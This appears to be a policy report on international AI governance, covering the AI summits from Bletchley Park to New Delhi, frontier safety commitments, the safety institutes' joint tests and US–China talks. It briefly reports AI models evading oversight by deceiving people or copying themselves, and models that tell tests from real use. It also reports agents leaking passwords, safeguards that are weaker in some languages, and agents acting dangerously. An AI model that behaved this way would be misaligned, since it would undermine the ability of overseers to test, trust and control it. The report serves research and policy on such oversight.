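Lawyers Hub concludes that African governments have learned to write AI strategies faster than they have learned to "fund, staff, and enforce" them. Its 97 researchers scored each state on 80 indicators. Every region scored highest on strategy and vision and lowest on implementation and impact. Protected budgets and independent oversight bodies were rare, and no national strategy explicitly addressed the conditions of Africans who label training data for foreign AI companies.

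Researchers at Strathmore University in Nairobi say in CIPIT's *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU-AI Continental Strategy* that governments may pick different priorities from overlapping texts, because the African Union's development agency had already produced a white paper and a roadmap on AI. They also found that the strategy's drafters paid too little attention to the most vulnerable users, and they warn that foreign funders may set the agenda.

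Defenders of the strategy can answer that its core projects do not begin until 2028 and that it has uses other than enforcement. Spiniello presents it as a way for African states to set out shared priorities and coordinate before international negotiations reach their final stages. Yilma and Mutung'u want AI legislation but give a reason for patience: if governments cannot enforce their data protection laws, an AI law copied from Europe may also go unenforced. They want legislators to look first at how African governments and foreign companies already use AI, and at who suffers when it fails.

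A case from Ghana shows the limits of that approach. In February 2026 the tax authority introduced software at Tema Port that compares importers' declarations with world prices. Customs revenue rose from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis within weeks, Boateng writes in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026). But traders could not find out how the software calculated its values, and every dispute went to an office in Accra that met twice a week. In April, freight and trade groups went on strike over the lack of a working appeals process.

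Ghana had enough capacity to use the system and collect the money, but it lacked an office that could hear appeals promptly. Such an office needs staff and clear procedures, but little computing power. The African Union's argument is persuasive for expensive tasks such as testing advanced models, but it is a weak excuse for a government that uses AI on its citizens without letting them challenge the result.

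Boateng is still fairly optimistic. Several EU states were also slow to set up the institutions that the AI Act requires, and African governments can design new ones without first dismantling old ones. The African Union can test this in its 2027 review, for which it plans an index of AI readiness. The index would be more useful if it counted funded regulators and the complaints they resolve, since mainly counting strategies would reward what governments already do well.

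## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park on the gravest risks of advanced AI. It invited China and the leading AI companies, which have no vote in the G7, OECD, African Union or European Union.

Most frontier models come from American or Chinese companies, so an agreement without either country would miss many of the systems that worried the hosts. The companies also had to attend because they know more about their models than any government does. The hosts wanted shared evidence before rules because governments did not yet agree on which dangers were real, and a law based on a wrong guess could burden harmless products and miss harmful ones. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the aim as identifying "next steps for the safe development of frontier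 AI", a much more modest goal than a treaty.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. In its announcement, the UK government (2023) stressed that the United States and China had both taken part. Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia also signed. The three African signatories were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined a year later.

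*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is best known for its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The governments were worried about both deliberate misuse and models that people fail to control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They admitted that nobody fully understood what frontier models could do.

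The governments at Bletchley Park made modest commitments. They agreed to identify risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. Each country would develop its own policies, working with others "as appropriate" and accepting that national approaches might differ. The governments also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They encouraged but did not require developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

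The declaration is about as weak as a G7 leaders' statement in its obligations and precision. It did not require any government to test or restrict AI models. It was valuable because China and the United States both signed it, accepting a shared description of the danger that later negotiators could start from.

On the second day, a smaller group discussed how to test models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. China is not on the list, although Britain had brought it to the summit.

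Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute, which a minister told the UK Parliament was the world's first, and asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science. Both still exist, although the institute has changed its name.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of the same ten countries that had discussed testing at Bletchley Park, together with the European Union, signed the Seoul Declaration. In an annex, they stated their ambition to link their AI safety institutes, a plan that led to the International Network. They also supported putting the Hiroshima Code of Conduct into practice.

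Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement on the second day. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley Park but did not sign this one, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. China's absence mattered because this was the most specific text on severe risks that any of the summits has produced.

The ministers named two kinds of severe risk, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A model might meaningfully help a non-state group make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to define thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit. The UK government's *New commitment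 to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that countries had never before agreed to develop shared thresholds.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. China's government signed neither Seoul statement, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the commitments. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

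Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires the framework to include thresholds, meaning points at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it. The company must explain how it chose them, give examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are. (AGORA is an archive of AI policy documents.)

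Suppose a company's threshold for unacceptable risk is a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The company tests its model before release and, where appropriate, during training. If the model can do this, the company adds precautions, such as filters that block dangerous questions, and then assesses the remaining risk. It should continue only if that risk is below the threshold. If no precautions can keep it there, the company has committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

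The commitments that companies made in Seoul are stricter than the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The companies accepted that they must not release a model whose risk reaches a certain level, and that it should be possible to tell when a model has reached that level.

But each company chooses its own thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but it does not need anyone's approval. A company could meet its commitment while setting a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it. It may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

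Outsiders have limited means of checking whether companies keep these promises. Companies can withhold details if disclosing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their models, so a company could answer that none do. No authority can punish a company for breaking the promises.

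### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants came from more than 100 countries, and safety was one subject among many. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists wider access to AI first among its priorities, which also include innovation, jobs, the environment and international cooperation.

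One short paragraph of the statement's six deals with "Trust and Safety". In it, the signatories praise the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, note the companies' voluntary commitments, and promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They do not mention weapons or loss of control. The statement also contains no thresholds for severe risk, although ministers had hoped to have proposals ready for this summit.

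China, India, the African Union Commission and the OECD signed the Paris summit statement, but the United States and Britain refused. ThePrint and other outlets reported that 58 countries had signed, but the published list includes Estonia twice, so the actual number is 57.

The United States and Britain, which refused to sign the statement, had different complaints. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A British government spokesperson said the text was not clear enough in practical terms about global governance and did too little on national security. Some observers took the refusals as a message to China, whose developer DeepSeek had just startled the industry, according to South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025). The British complaint is more awkward for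 the summits because Britain had started them.

The Paris summit created new bodies, mostly for purposes other than safety. Nine countries, including Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) describes a coalition on AI and the environment with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies but only ten countries. Participants also reaffirmed a promise, first made at the United Nations, to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which now exist.

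### New Delhi, February 2026, and plans for Geneva

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, went to New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit. But the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year, and a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". China still endorsed the summit's declaration, as did the United States and Britain, which had refused to endorse the one in Paris.

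Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries and two organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91, so governments probably kept joining after the summit. The embassy's list includes Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

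The declaration contains little that any of these governments would object to. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". A short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" supports industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policies. The declaration does not mention the earlier summits or the Seoul commitments.

Signatories of the New Delhi Declaration mostly "take note of" new initiatives instead of promising to fund or join them. These include the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice; a network of scientific institutions that use AI in research; and a charter that encourages wider access to basic AI resources. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". It also reported mixed feelings among people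 who had hoped the summit would help middle powers gain some influence over AI, instead of leaving its benefits to a few American and Chinese companies.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rösti wants developing countries to take part in AI and closer links between rules, science and practical uses. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will put the government's aims into practice (La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026)). Rösti has said that international governance of AI is good if it is "minimal" (Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026)). A return to work on thresholds seems unlikely unless other governments push for it.

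### The International AI Safety Report

The commitment to shared evidence made at Bletchley Park outlasted the summit's agenda. The report that Bengio agreed to lead became the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarizes research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. An interim edition came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

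Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a year was too long to wait between reports, so they were adding shorter updates. Bengio said in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* that the first, in October 2025, was meant to give governments current evidence and bridge the gap to the next full edition. A second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

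A team of more than 30 people writes the full report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a later draft goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gives technical feedback but has no veto, because the writers have full discretion over the content. The writers make no policy recommendations. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, provides part of the secretariat, so the work still depends a good deal on the British government, which began it.

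The 2026 edition centers on a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for firm evidence, people may suffer serious harm. Evidence may also become harder to get. The report found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a company could miss a dangerous capability before release. This finding weakens the Seoul commitments, because a company can stop at a threshold only if its tests show that a model has reached it.

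The United States government did not nominate anyone to the expert panel for the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, although American researchers and companies contributed to the text. The panel has nominees from 29 countries, including China. It had representatives from 30 countries when Bengio (2025) published the second update to the report.

It is also hard to show that governments use the report. Leaders in Seoul said they intended to draw on it to "guide and align" their policies. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition that highlighted the value of thresholds for dangerous capabilities and of "if-then" commitments, under which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. The declaration from the New Delhi summit, which his government hosted a few weeks later, contains neither idea. Neither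 that declaration nor the one from Paris mentions the report.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of their report as the summits widened their agenda. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable models, partly to avoid duplicating the new United Nations panel, which Bengio also co-chairs. That panel covers seven broad areas, from economic effects to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and published its first findings days before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026.

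### From catastrophic harm to shared benefits

The declarations show how far the summits' subject moved in little more than two years.

| Text | Signatories | Main danger named | Earlier summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | – |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Bletchley Park acknowledged |
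| Paris, 2025 | 57 countries and various organisations | Risks to information integrity | Both praised |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None, beyond "potential security aspects" | Not mentioned |

The summits' focus began to shift from safety towards innovation and inclusivity in Seoul, although the ministers there wrote about severe risks in more detail than those at any other summit. The leaders in Seoul presented safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Innovation and inclusivity then took up most of the Paris statement and nearly all of the New Delhi statement.

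For people who worry most about frontier AI, the summits lost their purpose. Development and access to AI were already discussed at the United Nations, the OECD and the African Union, but few other meetings brought China, the United States and the leading companies together on catastrophic risk. The change also came at a bad time. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Bengio told the UN Security Council that leading companies' agents had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways" and called for urgent action (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The next AI summit was still nine months away.

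Others regard the newer agenda as fairer. Three of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park were African, compared with 12 of the 87 on the embassy's list for New Delhi. Many of the newcomers have no frontier developers to supervise, and the African Union's worry about an "AI divide" is more pressing for them. A United Nations speech published by UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, described the need to prevent a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". The governments at Bletchley Park had already called for help for developing countries and a smaller digital divide.

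There were good reasons to widen the summits' agenda, but they did not require dropping severe risks. Ministers from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia signed the Seoul text, which covered both biological weapons and access to AI. Poor countries would also suffer in a pandemic started with the help of an AI model. Leaving out severe risks made agreement easier, which partly explains the long list of signatures in New Delhi.

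### Three signs of influence

Governments have since discussed AI risk in smaller groups and in pairs. A later agreement may cover similar ground to the summits without having resulted from them. Three signs help to test whether the summits contributed.

A later agreement may cite a summit or its declaration. Such a citation is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of the summit's influence because diplomats often mention earlier meetings out of courtesy. The Paris signatories praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, but most of their statement covered other subjects.

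A later agreement is stronger evidence of the summits' influence if it uses something they created, such as the International Network or the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments have to provide money and people for both, and without the summits they might have had to start from nothing. G7 ministers referred to the International Network in this way when they met in October 2026 to discuss the security of frontier AI. Even so, some governments would probably have set up institutes to test AI without a summit.

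A third sign of the summits' influence is that a later agreement takes up an agenda item that governments or companies first agreed on at a summit. The Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which predates the summits, covered biological weapons and models that copy themselves, so a later agreement on those dangers is not evidence of the summits' influence. Thresholds for intolerable risk are a better candidate, because companies and ministers from many countries first agreed to work on them in Seoul. The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice contains a similar requirement, which fits this sign, but the drafters could have taken the idea from safety policies that some developers had published before Bletchley Park.

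## Agreements among allied governments and their AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to make such tests reliable. Its staff might ask a model to find flaws in software or plan a laboratory procedure, then try to get around the safeguards that should stop it from helping. If they can test the model before release, the developer has time to fix what they find. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), Britain's institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

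Most institutes are not regulators and cannot fine a company, demand access to a model or stop a release. The European Union's AI Office does similar testing but also enforces the AI Act.

Britain launched its institute at the Bletchley Park summit, although a government task force had been doing related work since spring 2023. The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement standards and does not regulate AI companies.

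### The UK–US memorandum

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to do research together, share information and explore staff exchanges.

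In British practice, a memorandum of understanding is normally a political commitment, not a treaty. The UK government's summary mostly describes what the partners "intend" to do, and mentions no penalties and no way to settle disputes. The institutes would share information only as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. The contracts matter because a developer may give an institute access on condition that it keeps the results confidential.

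The British and American institutes promised a joint test in terms precise enough for outsiders to check. They kept the promise in autumn 2024, when they and Singapore's institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. That year the British and American institutes also went beyond the memorandum by jointly testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

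### Other agreements between pairs

Britain and Canada announced a partnership on AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible security standards, hold regular exchanges on frontier AI and explore coordinated evaluations. They can pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This secure channel gives the partnership a practical advantage over a larger group, because a detailed account of how a model helps with an attack could itself be dangerous.

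Britain signed a memorandum with Singapore in November 2024, under which their institutes would cooperate on research and work towards shared standards. It works with the Japanese and South Korean institutes on joint tests through the International Network. Singapore and South Korea have also run a test of their own, on whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work when nobody is attacking them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* explains that the idea came from problems they had seen in an earlier test by the International Network. (AISI stands for AI safety institute or, in Britain's case, AI Security Institute.)

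The European Union and the United States agreed in April 2024 to start a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the American AI safety institute. The AI Office signed a cooperation arrangement with Singapore that November. It has run hacking tests on AI agents with the British and Australian institutes, and it works with Japan's institute in the International Network.

In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. They planned for their AI institutes to develop good practice in measurement, study the most capable models and exchange staff. The United States paused work on the agreement that December because of disagreements over trade, but the two institutes continued to meet and publish guidance through the International Network.

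### The International Network

U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced plans for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). The network first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and China is not part of the network.

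The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance on matters such as interpreting test results, and helping more countries take part. Members "plan" to do these things, often "as appropriate", so the network is as voluntary as the UK–US memorandum. A fact sheet that NIST released at the network's launch (2024) lists more than $11 million in funding from governments and charities for research on the risks of AI-generated content.

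### What the joint tests found

Members of the International Network have completed three joint tests. They mainly wanted to learn how to test together, so none of the tests is a judgment on whether a product is safe.

| Test | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge | 14, for general knowledge |
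| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests of five kinds, including attempts to trick the model | 10 |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed agents, and two unnamed models for hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, and hacking | 9, for fraud and leaks |

In the first test, Singapore's institute measured a model's score on school mathematics problems at 89.9%, while the United States' institute measured the same model at 96.4%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Staff compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to how their software read the answers and to limits on answer length. After the corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

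A larger difference came from the instructions that the institutes gave the model. On reading comprehension, the American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in that test, compared with 73.3 in the British team's test, which used basic instructions. Neither team had made a mistake, but they had measured different things because the American team had tried harder to find out what the model could do at its best.

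*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, which Singapore led. Participants prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts and checked whether two models responded safely. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15%. In some languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Mandarin, a model would warn the user but still give part of the harmful instructions, which a tester who counted warnings as refusals would have missed.

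The third test covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, and Britain led on hacking. In one type of task, an agent had to post tweets from a file, but one tweet contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user what to do. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the testers used simulated tools, so a failure could not harm anyone, but the tasks were less realistic.

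According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents handled about 40% of the tasks safely in English, and the stronger agent handled about 57% safely in its best language. The best result in an earlier test of chat models was about 99%, but the tasks and models differed, so the comparison only suggests that agents are harder to make safe. Two other AI models also judged the results. They disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the reviewers for most languages.

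Faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40% of the hacking tasks that the models failed. A more capable model could probably have worked around the faults, but the scores may still have understated these models' abilities. This kind of error is worrying for an institute because it may make a model look less dangerous than it is.

These findings are useful to people who design tests but less useful to someone choosing a model, because the institutes did not match their safety results to named models in the second and third tests. The United States helped lead the first test but did not take part in the other two.

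### New names and narrower missions

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The government wanted it to concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had already been testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, so much of its work could continue.

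The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". CAISI also promised to keep advocating for American interests there.

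The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name too (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025), becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Britain took over as coordinator, to help shape the network's work on rigorous measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

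Cooperation continued under the new names. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting at which members confirmed the change, and all ten stayed. The American government probably found it easier to support a network about measurement than one about safety. But members have since put more effort into how to run tests and less into what governments should conclude from the results.

### Guidance on good tests

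In February 2026, the International Network published eight points of agreement and some open questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recommends that evaluators decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and consider different languages and cultures. Members had not agreed on how to test whole AI systems or how much evaluators should disclose. Publishing a full test for biological weapons knowledge, for example, could help both other evaluators and people who want such weapons.

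Members met again in Seoul in July and completed their first detailed guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. *Best Practice* advises them to define the ability being measured, choose a suitable set of questions and check whether the model may have seen those questions in training. They should then try to get the model to perform at the level the test requires, and compare a sample of the automated grades with human judgements.

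This advice follows closely from the joint tests, in which small technical choices changed the scores and AI judges missed problems that people noticed. But the guide leaves out many of the tests that matter most for severe risks, including attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes the interpretation of results, one of the network's original priorities. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

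### The dispute over access in September 2026

The American government became much more involved in testing models during 2026. In June, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary reviews of the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. The same month, Anthropic took two models offline to comply with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

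Later that month, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute until the American government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and explained that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept one model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute.

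The request did not clearly conflict with the 2024 memorandum. Under that agreement, the institutes intended to share information, but neither government promised that companies would hand over unreleased models. The companies had been giving Britain access voluntarily, so they could stop.

The American government reversed its request after 17 days. According to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give the British institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take this access for granted. They want it to develop other strengths, such as helping private testing firms meet common standards and researching ways to identify and trace AI agents.

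### Which agreements came from the summits

An agreement may show a summit's influence by citing the summit, using something it created, or taking up an item that participants first agreed on there. The three agreements with the clearest public record compare as follows.

| Agreement | Cites a summit | Uses something from a summit | Takes up a summit's agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US memorandum, 2024 | Yes, Bletchley Park | The British institute | Yes, government testing of models |
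| UK–Canada partnership, renewed 2026 | No | The British institute | Partly, through shared evaluations |
| International Network, 2024 | Yes, Seoul | The British institute | Yes, linking the institutes |

Of these arrangements, the International Network can most plausibly be called a product of the summits. In Seoul, leaders stated their ambition to link the institutes, and the network's founders said their work built on that statement. The network's joint tests and guidance therefore came indirectly from the summits, as did the Singapore–South Korea test, which followed up the network's third exercise.

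The evidence that the summit led to the UK–US memorandum is nearly as strong. In the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), the minister who signed the memorandum said it would help the institutes "follow through on commitments" made at Bletchley Park. The American government gave the same explanation in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. But Britain had set up its task force before the summit, and the two countries already cooperated closely on security. They might well have signed something similar without the summit, though probably later.

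The renewed partnership with Canada derives less directly from the summits. It relies on the institutes, but its text refers to earlier agreements between the two countries and more recent concerns about frontier AI, and does not mention a summit. The 2025 technology agreement has an even weaker link to the summits, because cooperation between the institutes is a small part of a deal about trade, energy and research. The Singaporean arrangements with Britain and the AI Office depend on the institutes, but that alone is weak evidence of the summits' influence, since governments were setting up such bodies for their own reasons by late 2024.

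### Consent to test and trust in the results

The main criticism of the institutes is that they depend on the companies they examine. A developer can decide which model to share, how early and with how much access. An institute that publishes an embarrassing result might worry about losing access to the next model. The September dispute added the problem that a company may be willing to cooperate while its home government objects.

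An institute needs no permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights. UK AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Governments can learn from these tests which abilities are about to spread widely. The tests cannot replace early access to the most capable closed models, because people may have been using those models for months before open-weight models match them.

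Defenders of the institutes reply that governments need to trust each other's measurements before they can write sensible rules. The first joint test supports this argument. If a law had required extra precautions for any model that scored above 93% on a test of a dangerous ability, a gap like the one on school mathematics would have meant that the same model needed precautions in the United States but not in Singapore. Governments would have argued about the model, even though the gap came from a difference in testing software.

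That is a good reason to settle methods before setting numerical limits, but it does not explain why access should be voluntary. An institute could have a legal right to examine models while its staff are still working out how best to test them. The AI Office already does both. It belongs to the International Network, helped run the hacking tests, and since August 2026 has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models sold in the European Union.

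One advantage of voluntary access is that a company may show a trusted institute an unfinished model that no law would require it to hand over. The British institute tested models before release for years through voluntary access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need new legislation to establish a right of access. Even then, Britain could order an American developer to provide a model while the US government asked the developer to withhold it. Britain could threaten to keep the model off its market, but that would do little to protect British networks from someone using it abroad.

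## Government talks with China on AI risk

The governments in the International Network can compare test results because most were already security or trade partners. China is outside the network and has no such relationship with the United States, so the two governments started with the more basic risk that one might mistake an AI accident for an attack by the other. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warn that powers that distrust each other could easily misread cyber incidents involving AI as intentional escalation.

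### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. Officials held the first round in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results "modest".

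One reason may be that the two governments sent different kinds of people. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with the science and industry ministries in support. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The Americans wanted to discuss technology and national security.

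In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI before the new dialogue. The understanding is narrow, because a president who personally orders a launch has kept to it even if he acted on faulty AI software that wrongly detected incoming missiles.

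### A pause, then a return through trade talks

The Geneva talks did not continue after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. A person involved in the handover, quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), had urged Trump's team to continue them but found it "far more laissez-faire" about AI. Officials said this changed in spring 2026 because Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, alarmed both governments.

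When Trump visited Beijing that May, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two leading AI powers needed to work together (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Paul Triolo, a consultant, thought officials might at best agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

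China and the United States held talks on AI in New York on 20 September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations. Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026) names the participants as He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

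An American official thought it "made sense" for Bessent to lead because he and Greer already handled relations with China. Before the talks, ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026) reported that the whole meeting was due to last only a few hours and also to cover trade and rare earths.

This arrangement has advantages over Geneva. A vice premier and a treasury secretary can commit their governments in ways a department head cannot, and trade officials meet often (this was their eighth round). But neither man is an expert on AI, and a government might be tempted to trade a safety measure for a tariff cut.

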